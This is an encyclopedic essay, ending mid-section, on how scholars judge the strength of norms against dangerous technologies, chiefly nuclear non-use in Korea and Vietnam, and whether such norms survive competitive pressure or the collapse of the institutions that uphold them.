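# Whether norms against dangerous technology survive competition and institutional collapse

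## What a norm of restraint is and how its strength is judged

Some dangerous technologies stay unused, or mostly unused, partly because enough people believe that building them, testing them or using them against an enemy would be wrong. Such beliefs have formed about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and some lines of scientific research. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much these beliefs matter once a rival could gain by ignoring them, and about what remains of them when the treaty, state or society that upheld them fails.

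The most debated case is nuclear weapons. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Few people expected this. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years.

### Norms, taboos, traditions and institutions

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave, along with disapproval of those who don't. The usual academic definition, from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The "ought" separates a norm from a habit or a prudent policy. Jurkovich's *What Is . . . and Isn't . . . a Norm?* (2019) requires a sense of oughtness, a defined actor and a specific behaviour expected of that actor, all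 clear enough that people can identify a violator. Nuclear non-use meets this test because the actors are the states that own the weapons and the behaviour is not using them first, but a general feeling that nuclear war would be terrible fails it because no particular actor could violate it. A restraint norm is a norm against developing, testing, possessing or using a technology because of the harm it can do.

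A taboo is a norm so deeply held that people hardly consider breaking it, whatever the gain. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) applies the word to nuclear weapons. She defines the taboo as the belief about non-use rather than the non-use itself, so how far the belief caused the behaviour remains an open question. She concedes that the word was too strong for the early years, although some officials were already using it then.

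Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition*, thinks the word "taboo" is too strong even now. He points out that a taboo forbids even discussing its violation, whereas nuclear states have military strategies that call for nuclear use in some circumstances and have considered it in several crises. He prefers to speak of a tradition of non-use, a habit of restraint that rests on reputation and fear of setting a precedent. In his account, leaders deter themselves because the horrific effects of a nuclear attack would damage the attacker's reputation. The survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* also fits the weaker word, at least for the American public, who showed only a slight aversion to nuclear use. The choice of word matters for prediction because leaders can revise a tradition when circumstances change. Paul believed in 2010 that the United States, Russia, Britain and France were already doing so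 by widening the conditions under which they might strike.

Sociologists use "institution" for a bundle of related norms and practices, such as sovereignty. In the narrower sense that matters for questions of collapse, an institution is a formal body or set of rules, such as a treaty, an inspectorate or a state agency, that sets out or enforces a norm. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, institutions help a norm by settling what counts as a violation and by giving states procedures for joint disapproval and sanctions. After the 1991 Gulf War, the formal rules on chemical and biological weapons helped states coordinate sanctions on Iraq and an intrusive inspection regime. But a norm can spread without such help. Women's suffrage spread in much the same way in Latin America, which had an intergovernmental commission on women from 1928, as in regions that had none. A norm is therefore separate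 from its institutions, and one may outlive the other.

### Developing, testing, possessing, using

A restraint norm may forbid any of four acts, and the nuclear record shows that states can avoid one while doing others on a large scale. Tannenwald counts as "use" only dropping or launching a weapon outside a test. She excludes threats, deterrence and promises to allies, although states have relied on nuclear weapons for all three. In her later book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she notes that the world had nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the arms race in the 1980s. She argues that using them became less and less acceptable over the decades of that arms race.

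The law on nuclear weapons is just as uneven. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most of its members from acquiring them but lets five states keep theirs, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits test explosions. When Tannenwald wrote in 1999, no treaty explicitly outlawed the use of nuclear weapons. The World Court had found in 1996 that using or threatening to use them was "generally" unlawful, but it could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake. A 2017 treaty bans their use, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

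States' behaviour has also differed from one act to another. Sweden and Switzerland once assumed that they would acquire nuclear weapons as the latest in modern weaponry, but later gave up the idea. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so from 2006, yet none of the three has used one in war. So a claim that "the nuclear norm" has held or failed is too vague to assess until someone specifies the act. A state that has never built a weapon cannot use one, so the norm against acquisition also helps prevent use. Among states with large arsenals, restraint depends entirely on the norm against use.

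### How norms form, and where the standard account stops

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a norm's "life cycle" in three stages. In the first, emergence, committed individuals called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade states to accept a new standard. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, sought neutrality for medical staff and the wounded after he saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and they always compete with existing norms. Dunant's circle had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medics as spoils of war.

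If enough states adopt the norm, roughly a third of them by Finnemore and Sikkink's estimate, it reaches a tipping point. They add that it matters which states adopt it, since a ban on land mines, for example, needs states that make them. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to win over twenty states, and then some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. This rapid spread is the second stage, the norm cascade, in which governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, want to conform, or want others to think well of them. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, helped by professional training and habit. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that many norms never reach the tipping point.

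The sequence ends at internalisation, so it has no stage for decline. The political scientist Charli Carpenter pointed out this gap on the blog Duck of Minerva while discussing Ryder McKeown's extension of the sequence, which added a stage of "norm regress". McKeown used American interrogation practices after the attacks of September 2001 as his example. Carpenter doubted his evidence because it relied on the apathy of the American public, and the reactions of other states would have been a better indicator. She did accept that breaking a rule and denying it differs from claiming that the rule no longer applies, a distinction that matters for any norm of restraint. Decline can also cascade, with each violation making the next more likely.

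### Why compliance is a poor measure of strength

Compliance alone doesn't show that a norm is strong, because compliance is any behaviour that accords with the norm, whatever the reason. A weapon can go unused for reasons unrelated to right and wrong. It may be useless for the task, its owner may fear retaliation, or nobody may have been tempted to use it. The political scientist John Mueller argues that the industrial powers no longer wanted major war of any kind, which would make nuclear weapons irrelevant to the long peace between them. Tannenwald rejects that argument but accepts that luck played some part in the outcome.

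Treaties have the same problem. States choose their treaties, so high compliance may only show that the treaties required little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She counts wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals and in one that has not, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues therefore ask about a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

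Their model of a tariff agreement shows why depth matters. Two states agree to cut tariffs, and if one cheats, the other suspends the deal for some number of rounds. The deal holds if the one-round gain from cheating, *g*, is no larger than the loss per round of suspension, *L*, added up over *n* later rounds that each count for a little less than the one before:

*g* ≤ *L* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ)

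Here *d* is the weight a state gives the next round relative to the present one, which Downs and colleagues set at 0.95. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. A two-round suspension is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because with *d* at 0.95 the sum in brackets never exceeds 19. The exact figures apply only to the tariff example, but the same reasoning applies to weapons, where the problem is probably worse because a state that cheats on a ban might win the war before any punishment begins. Perfect compliance with a ban on something nobody wants is therefore weak evidence that the norm is strong.

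The Korean War shows how hard it is to separate the causes of restraint. In 1950 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had several military objections to using atomic bombs: the stockpile was too small to spare any from the defence of Europe, they saw few useful targets in Korea, and an indecisive strike might weaken the bomb's deterrent effect elsewhere. Early on, officials also worried about provoking the Soviet Union. State Department staff warned that the bomb would horrify world opinion even if it did no more damage than conventional weapons. Because all of these considerations weighed against use, the fact that the bombs were not used does not show how much each one contributed.

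Tannenwald looks at how decision-makers reasoned. If only material factors mattered, the records should contain talk of escalation, targets and stockpiles, and nothing about right and wrong. If a norm mattered, officials should mention it, either as a penalty they would face because of other people's beliefs or as their own conviction that "we just don't do things like this". She also asks who bears the burden of proof. In 1945 it lay with the few officials who doubted that using the bomb was wise, and she argues that it later moved to those who wanted to use it.

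This improves on counting violations but leaves two difficulties. The fear of a damaged reputation looks like ordinary self-interest, but the damage would occur only because others think nuclear use is wrong, so the same sentence in an archive can be evidence of either self-interest or a norm. And a fully internalised norm should leave little trace, as Finnemore and Sikkink observe, because people don't discuss options they never consider. This makes such a norm hard to distinguish from an absence of temptation.

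### Measuring strength before the test comes

There is also a danger of arguing in a circle, by calling a norm strong because it held and then explaining that it held because it was strong. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro tried to avoid this in 1997 with three measures that a researcher can take before the crisis arrives. Specificity is how clearly the rule defines what it permits and forbids. Durability is how long the rule has existed and how well it has come through earlier challenges. Concordance is how widely states accept it, in treaties and in what their diplomats say. (When Legro tried the measures on the Second World War, they predicted restraint less well than the organisational culture of armed forces did, meaning their beliefs about the right way to fight.)

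Nuclear non-use scores well on specificity, since even a small nuclear explosion in war would breach the norm, although the World Court's exception leaves the law less clear than the custom. Its durability is high and grows every year. Concordance is more mixed. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly called for a ban, and China has promised from the start not to use nuclear weapons first, but Tannenwald records that the United States steadily resisted any specific legal prohibition on first use.

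Other scholars measure strength differently and so reach different conclusions. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, measures it by how precise collective expectations are, how many situations they cover, and how many important actors share them. On her account, a norm that comes to cover fewer cases can grow stronger if more states then accept it, whereas Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn count such narrowing as a loss. The review *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that researchers often combine several dimensions, including compliance, and have often reached competing conclusions as a result. It seems safest to judge a norm's robustness, meaning how widely people accept it and how far it guides what they do, separately from compliance in any one case. Norm erosion is then a lasting loss of robustness, which a single violation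 does not establish.

### Two kinds of stress

Competitive pressure is the loss an actor expects if it holds back and a rival does not. It depends on what the actor believes about the rival, so it can be intense even when the rival is holding back. It also varies with the technology, since a state risks almost nothing by forgoing a weapon of little military value but may risk defeat by forgoing a decisive one.

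Institutional collapse is the failure of whatever upheld the norm, which may be a treaty, a state or a whole society. When a treaty lapses or its members leave, states lose an agreed definition of a violation and a procedure for responding to one, but the governments and their beliefs remain. A state's collapse is more serious because it removes the officials who guarded the weapons and were accountable for them, though other states can still condemn misuse. The collapse of a whole society is more serious still because a norm consists of shared expectations, and the people who held them may be dead, scattered or preoccupied with survival.

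There are three main views on whether restraint norms survive these stresses. The first is that they outlast violations and pressure because they are embedded in wider social structures. Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz argue that norms die only when the associated part of social life disappears. Realists, who explain international politics by power and material interest, expect competition to override restraint whenever the two conflict. The third view is that norms survive only under certain conditions. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) conclude in *International Norm Disputes* that norms tend to weaken once challengers dispute their validity, but stay robust if the dispute is only about how they apply and does not become permanent.

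## The view that such norms outlast violations and pressure

In the 1950s several senior American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that people everywhere would accept their use as soon as they could get them. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought that tactical weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, would inevitably come to count as conventional. He wanted to speed this up, and Tannenwald (2009), in *The Korean War*, quotes him in October 1953 on the need to "remove the taboo" from their use. Episodes like this one, in which powerful officials wanted to get rid of a norm and failed, are central to the case that restraint norms are durable.

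Tannenwald (2005) argues in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that the nuclear taboo developed against the wishes of the United States, which wanted to keep its right to rely on the bomb and resisted every proposed ban. Pressure for the taboo came from a grassroots anti-nuclear movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. The strategic stalemate between the superpowers also helped, but only from the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed. If she is right, the norm never simply reflected the strongest state's interests, and it need not lapse when those interests change.

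### Three sources of restraint

Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War*, looks for three things that could keep a government from using nuclear weapons: public opinion at home, opinion abroad, and the leaders' own belief that it would be wrong. The first two work even on a leader with no scruples, who would still count other people's disapproval as a disadvantage. A leader's own belief doesn't depend on how others would react, but its influence ends when that leader leaves office. A norm supported by all three should be hard to dislodge, because one can weaken while the others remain.

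### Korea

On 28 June 1950, three days after North Korea attacked the South, Dwight Eisenhower, a former army chief of staff, went to the Pentagon and urged his old subordinates to consider using one or two atomic bombs if they could find suitable targets. The Joint Chiefs had military objections, and the fear of drawing in the Soviet Union also weighed against using the bomb. The State Department diplomat John Emmerson made the moral argument in a memo to Dean Rusk, quoted by History News Network. He argued that an atomic attack would seriously damage America's moral position and that many countries then supporting the war would denounce it. He expected revulsion throughout Asia if the next bomb, like the first two, fell on Asians.

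Emmerson's point was about world opinion, and he could make it without sharing the revulsion. President Truman seems to have gone further. The civilian deaths in Japan dismayed him, and he came to regard nuclear weapons as a last resort. Eisenhower, who succeeded him in January 1953, said publicly in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them like a bullet. Dulles claimed in *Life* magazine in 1956 that he had helped end the Korean War by warning Beijing of a nuclear attack, a story Dingman treats warily in *Atomic Diplomacy During the Korean War*. The change of president thus removed much of the conviction against nuclear use at the top of the government, and the bomb still went unused. But the armistice came only six months after Eisenhower took office, so the war hardly tested his administration's restraint.

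The Korean War left two conflicting lessons. Ball, an under-secretary of state in the 1960s, called the American decision not to use nuclear weapons there a "self-denying ordinance", and others treated it as a precedent to respect. But many in the army concluded that the United States should never again fight China on land without nuclear weapons.

### Vietnam

Vietnam is the stronger test because most of the material obstacles of 1950 were gone. The United States had plenty of small nuclear warheads, some of them aboard aircraft carriers in the region, and its planners could name ports, bridges, railways and airfields to hit. It accepted defeat and 58,000 American deaths without using one.

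The planners mostly had a war with China in mind. Pacific Command's plans provided for nuclear or conventional strikes inside China if Chinese troops intervened. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, saw no other way to stop a large communist army on the ground.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of direct retaliation counted "very little, if at all". China and the Soviet Union had fallen out, and American intelligence thought that neither was likely to intervene unless the United States invaded the North, bombed China or attacked Soviet ships. Johnson worried instead about uncontrolled escalation. A nuclear strike could bring in China, and the war with China could then require more strikes and perhaps force Moscow to respond. His advisers disagreed bitterly about how likely this was. Eisenhower, whom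 Johnson consulted in February 1965, thought China would stay out and advised him not to feel bound by the "gentleman's agreement" against using the bomb.

George Ball had written the fullest political case against using nuclear weapons the previous October. His memo had more than a dozen paragraphs on the damage to American leadership and only one sentence on Soviet intervention in response to a nuclear strike. His main fear was that using even one American bomb would make the weapon legitimate and so free the Soviet Union from the restraints of world opinion. He also expected the charge that America would use the bomb only on nonwhite people, much as Emmerson had over Korea.

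Some of the decision-makers also thought nuclear use was wrong. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first. Dean Rusk, by then secretary of state, wrote that he would not have joined in ordering a first strike, except perhaps against a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. Bundy believed both men would have resigned if Johnson had asked for a decision to use the bomb in Vietnam. These commitments contradicted official American policy, which relied on the threat of first use.

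Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the military research institute RAND, favoured using nuclear weapons in Vietnam and wanted to know exactly why officials objected. In 1965 he described a series of imaginary weapons to State Department planners. One was a giant cannon that used a small nuclear explosion to fire conventional explosives over hundreds of miles. The nuclear blast would happen far from the battlefield, possibly inside the United States, and only conventional effects would reach the enemy. The planners unanimously rejected it. Concern about precedent could explain their decision, but concern for Vietnamese civilians can't.

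At Khe Sanh in early 1968, between 15,000 and 20,000 North Vietnamese troops surrounded 6,000 American marines. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, began to assemble a secret group to study nuclear options because he thought few civilians would die in an area that was almost uninhabited. Washington stopped the study almost immediately for fear of a leak, and President Johnson was furious that any planning had started. This partly answers Paul's objection that a real taboo would forbid even discussing a violation, because although the generals did discuss one, their civilian superiors tried to make them stop.

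Public opinion was less steady, with support for nuclear use rising from about 15 percent early in the war to a peak of 42 percent. Politicians who proposed it still did badly. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, suggested clearing jungle with small nuclear weapons, and Johnson answered that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". Tannenwald thinks that Goldwater's remarks contributed significantly to his landslide defeat, and that the controversy strengthened the norm he was challenging.

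Richard Nixon became president in 1969 without Johnson's scruples. By his own account, he considered using nuclear weapons even before his inauguration but rejected the idea because of the uproar it would cause at home and abroad. That February his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, forwarded a preliminary report by the Joint Chiefs to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. The Chiefs listed the use of atomic, biological or chemical weapons as one option and warned that Congress and the public would react very strongly. The norm outlasted the officials who believed in it because their successors still expected other people to enforce it. This is probably the best evidence in Tannenwald's account that the norm is durable.

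### The rival reading

The same records support an explanation in which the taboo matters much less. In 1966 four scientists from the JASONs, a group that advised the Pentagon, studied what tactical nuclear weapons could do in Vietnam. They estimated that closing supply routes such as the Ho Chi Minh trail would take 3,000 of these weapons a year. Enemy soldiers were poor targets because they moved through forest in small groups, and American bases would be very exposed if the Soviet Union or China gave the guerrillas similar weapons. The scientists concluded that using nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage. The National Interest's *Why the U.S. Military Didn’t Use Nuclear Weapons During the Korean War* (2017) gives similar reasons for Korea, where the gain was uncertain and the communist powers might have escalated.

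However, the four scientists had moral objections from the start. They wrote in a hard-boiled military style because they thought it would persuade the Pentagon. An archived argument about military usefulness may therefore have been written for moral reasons. It still had to be a good argument, and nobody knows whether the report changed any official's mind.

Khe Sanh is also a limited test of the taboo, because the marines never became desperate. B-52 bombers dropped more than 100,000 tons of explosives on five square miles around them. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that he did not expect to need nuclear weapons there, but that the Chiefs would recommend them if he was wrong. The taboo stopped a study, but no one knows whether it would have stopped a nuclear strike to save 6,000 marines.

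The officials' later testimony also deserves some suspicion. McNamara insisted in 1997 that nuclear use had been morally unacceptable and that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision. But in April 1965 he had told reporters that inhibitions on using the weapons were not overwhelming, which Tannenwald interprets as a bluff. Rusk made an exception for a Soviet attack on Europe, the case in which the stakes were highest. An article in War on the Rocks accepts that the taboo almost certainly exists but gives far more weight to national interest and domestic politics. *Containing the Atom*, which examines the American official Paul Nitze, concludes that non-use is a tradition that influences policymakers without binding them.

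The evidence seems to favour a middle position. Norms discouraged nuclear use in Vietnam and kept officials from considering it closely, while military doubts made the norm easier to obey. But neither the Korean War nor the Vietnam War put much competitive pressure on that norm. North Korea and North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, so the United States did not fall behind a nuclear rival by holding back. It resisted the temptation to use nuclear weapons to escape a war it could survive losing. Tannenwald notes that the Soviet Union also accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, which suggests that such restraint was not peculiar to Americans. But that war also put little competitive pressure on the norm.

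### Why norms might rarely die

Tannenwald explains how one norm held, while Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that norms in general can survive even high levels of violation. They re-examine four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: those against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the one requiring states to declare war. They think these scholars were wrong to study each norm as a separate thing with its own life cycle, and to treat compliance as the main sign of its strength. Compliance fluctuates, and a norm that appears to be declining in one period may return later in a different form.

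On this account, the larger body of norms and practices around a norm sustains it. Tannenwald, for example, traces the moral core of the nuclear taboo to older principles of war, which forbid attacks on non-combatants and destruction out of proportion to the military aim. Anyone who wants to abolish the taboo has to argue against those principles as well, or explain why they don't apply. Percy and Sandholtz accept that a norm dies if the whole area of social life it governs vanishes. Otherwise, they expect that the norm will become obsolete as it loses relevance, that another norm will replace it, or that actors will modify it by adding exceptions or extending it to new kinds of conduct.

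Some scholars make a similar argument about norm clusters, which are sets of norms on the same problem that support one another. The nuclear cluster includes the norms against acquisition and testing, regional nuclear-free zones, arms control agreements, and promises by the nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Tannenwald argues that each adds another forum in which a government would have to defend a nuclear strike, which raises the burden of proof. If one agreement lapsed, the others would still mark nuclear weapons as different. This protection depends on how independent the parts are. For instance, the promises to non-nuclear states apply only to members of the treaty, so its collapse would damage the promises too.

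### Whether the claim can fail, and what a modified norm restrains

Percy and Sandholtz's thesis is hard to refute because they define a norm's death as ceasing to exist in any form, and most norms leave some trace. They count a norm that loses half its content as modified, and one that states abandon for another as replaced. A norm that vanished without a successor while the activity it governs carried on would count against the thesis, and Panke and Petersohn think this does happen. They argue that a precise norm dies when its challengers are stronger than its defenders and the wider context is changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit the new conditions. In their account, a vague norm in a stable context survives.

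The norm against using nuclear weapons is strong partly because it is precise, so everyone would recognise a violation. But Panke and Petersohn's argument implies that this precision also makes the norm hard to bend. A government could not easily present a small nuclear strike as compliance, so other states would have to either condemn the strike and restore the norm or accept that it had ended.

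Whether a norm still stops anyone matters more for restraint than whether it exists in some form. Chafetz and Pozen (2019), writing about the unwritten rules of American government, explain how a norm can survive in name only. They argue that the main danger is "decomposition" rather than open rejection by politicians. In decomposition, officials reinterpret a norm in ways they present as compliant until it constrains them much less. This argument is in tension with the conclusion of Zimmermann and colleagues that disputes over how a norm applies usually leave it robust.

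After September 2001, the American government narrowed the definition of torture in its interrogation policy and created exclusions. Percy and Sandholtz count this as a challenge that the norm survived, while *How Norms Die* describes the restrictions on torture and assassination as crumbling even though they had once seemed well internalised. Both descriptions may be accurate. Officials who redefine torture still concede that it is forbidden, and a later government can use that concession to restore the old rule, but the concession does not protect prisoners in the meantime.

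Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* makes the more general point that it is hard to see how a norm can guide behaviour if the meaning of compliance keeps shifting. One answer it offers is that the parties can settle a norm's meaning for a while by compromise. A practical test would be whether the norm still forbids an act it used to forbid, and whether anyone gives up something they want as a result. The norm against using nuclear weapons did well on this test in Vietnam. Goldwater wanted an exception for very small warheads and Westmoreland was willing to consider one for nearly uninhabited areas, but the Johnson administration refused both.

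### Technologies that nobody pursued

Supporters of the durability view can also point to technologies that states never built. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as twenty-five more states might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade, yet only nine states have them today (Knox and Squassoni, 2021). Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, lists many such cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

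*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) adds civilian examples, including human cloning and much medical research. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. Scientists have barely pursued human genetic modification in any country, even without an explicit agreement between governments. Both Maas and Grace wanted to know whether societies could slow down AI, and Maas warns that AI lacks some of the features that made restraint easier elsewhere, such as a long development period with no profitable products.

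One objection is that many of these projects were too expensive or didn't work. High costs helped end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. *Death Dust*, a comparative study of radiological weapons programmes, asks whether such weapons were "fundamentally inefficient". Countries also had several reasons to forgo nuclear weapons. In 1963 the US Defense Department listed cost and lack of military need alongside moral pressure, and Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes bargains in which allies gave up nuclear ambitions in return for protection. Grace herself wonders whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons "just aren't useful". Maas finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure behind only a few of his cases.

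He replies that restraint is easy to overlook in hindsight, because people remember the weapons that states built, forget the ones they shelved, and tend to assume that a shelved design could never have worked. That is plausible, but violations are also easy to overlook when states keep them secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

A better reply is that restraint can itself make a technology perform badly. The research group AI Impacts, where Grace works, looks for cases in which an actor gave up substantial gains from a technology out of concern for harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, and *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by his colleague Rick Korzekwa, draws lessons from these cases. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt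 by a steady fraction. Then regulation and public opposition slowed construction, and engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply. Someone who looked only at today's prices might conclude that nuclear power had failed on cost alone.

Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, shows the same circularity. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year and that the global benefit would be $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Governments hold back because too little research exists to show that the risks are small, and opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has prevented that research. The case also shows that a norm can keep some of its force after it changes. Scientists avoided the topic altogether until a prominent colleague broke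 the taboo in 2006. The number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years, but field experiments still met strong resistance.

In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Drug companies did not run them in time, since defying regulators and medical ethics could have ruined a company. Korzekwa's biggest doubt about all three cases is that the benefits would have gone largely to the public, so it isn't clear that any one company or government was giving up much. Some rules also loosened when the stakes rose. Russia and China relaxed some of their restrictions on vaccine development during the pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries did, according to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*.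 A rival also could not have used the technology in any of the three cases to defeat a country that refused it.

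## The view that competition overrides restraint

A country that refuses human challenge trials may get its vaccines later, but a rival can't conquer it by getting vaccines sooner. Realists consider a harder case for restraint, a weapon that one state could use to defeat another that has given it up. They expect governments to forgo such a weapon only while doing so puts them at little disadvantage, and to stop once a rival could gain by having it alone. Officials may sincerely think the weapon is wrong, but realists argue that such scruples seldom decide the matter when national survival seems to be at stake, and that most of what looks like a norm is prudence.

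### Nuclear restraint without a norm

Rationalists explain nuclear non-use by what leaders expected to gain and lose. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) describes three expectations that could be enough to prevent use. Leaders may see no military advantage, because conventional weapons would work as well. They may fear retaliation from the enemy or its nuclear-armed ally. Or they may fear setting a precedent that makes it easier for others to use nuclear weapons in a later crisis.

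T. V. Paul relies on precedent and reputation because fear of direct retaliation can't explain why nuclear states didn't use the bomb against enemies that had none. But a nuclear strike can only set a precedent if governments already treat non-use as the rule, so even his explanation depends on a shared expectation of non-use.

Rationalists and believers in a taboo predict different things if the consequences of using nuclear weapons change. If prudence explains restraint, restraint should weaken as the weapons become more useful in battle and less likely to bring disaster on the user. Some newer weapons nearly fit that description.

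### Why precise weapons separate cost from credibility

Goddard and Larkin complain that scholars treat fear of retaliation as one thing when it has two parts. Cost is the damage that retaliation would do. Credibility is how likely the attacker thinks retaliation is. In the simplest version, an attacker holds back if

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of retaliation, *C* the damage it would do and *G* the gain from attacking. If the gain is worth 10 and retaliation would cost 1,000, a 2 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter, since the expected loss is 20.

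American strategists argued for decades about whether the probability of retaliation, *p*, mattered more than the harm it would do, *C*. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration threatened massive retaliation, which made *C* enormous. Critics replied that *p* was too low, because in a crisis the policy would leave the United States to choose between surrender and suicide. Later planners wanted smaller options that a president might actually use. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought these were unnecessary, since even a possibility of nuclear retaliation should deter anyone. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote at length about how leaders could make their threats believable.

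Precise low-yield weapons change both parts in opposite directions. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, carries a 300-kiloton warhead, roughly twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and half of its warheads should land within 120 to 200 metres of the target. The B61-12 bomb has settings of 0.3, 1.5, 10 and 50 kilotons and may land within five metres. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman warheads and perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. The estimate assumes that the weapons explode in the air, which limits fallout, and does not cover targets in cities.

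Suppose a defender replaces its very destructive weapons with precise ones, so that the loss from retaliation, *C*, falls from 1,000 to 50. If the attacker now puts the probability of retaliation, *p*, at 50 percent, the expected loss rises to 25 and deterrence is stronger than before. If the attacker puts *p* at only 10 percent, the expected loss is 5 and the attack goes ahead. Whether deterrence holds depends on how far *p* rises, and nobody can observe *p* before the crisis.

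With precise weapons, an attacker can also carry out a small strike that kills few people. Such a strike might provoke only limited retaliation, or none, which lowers both *p* and *C*. General James Cartwright, a former commander of American nuclear forces, said of the weapons' precision, "Does it make them more usable? It could be." Very high accuracy is also dangerous because a state that fears losing its missiles to a surprise attack has a reason to fire them first.

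Someone could accept every rationalist premise and still not know whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Moral explanations are similarly divided. A smaller weapon that spares civilians removes much of the objection for people who oppose killing civilians, but none of it for people who oppose nuclear weapons as such.

### Why rivalry might select against restraint

The more general argument doesn't depend on how leaders reason. The political scientist Allan Dafoe made it in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Societies adopt or refuse technologies for many reasons, but those that adopt technologies that give them a military or economic advantage tend to conquer the others, outgrow them or frighten them into copying. After enough time, most of the surviving societies will have adopted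 these technologies, whatever their members thought about them. Dafoe confined the claim to long periods and large scales, and he argued that people have far more freedom where rivals are weak or distant.

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no world authority can reliably stop states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too. Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis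 is false, though he does not claim to know that it is true.

Norms are a weak defence against some of Nick Bostrom's "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. If a million people could each make a weapon that destroys a city, and only one in 100,000 was willing to, there would still be ten attackers, so a norm with 99.999 percent compliance would fail. In another of his cases, a technology lets either of two states safely disarm the other by striking first. Each would have to fear that the other was about to strike, even if neither wanted war. Precise nuclear weapons raise a milder form of this worry.

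The selection argument has gaps, though. It assumes that refusing a weapon puts a state at a disadvantage, but some weapons give their owners little advantage. A biological weapon, for instance, has a relatively high chance of infecting the side that uses it. The argument also assumes that the losers disappear or imitate the winners. Conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945, so selection by elimination must now be slow, and fear of falling behind probably does more to override restraint. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model that fear and find that it has limits. In their model, a state that is behind does not deploy a risky technology while it remains behind, if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the state has little capability.

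### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

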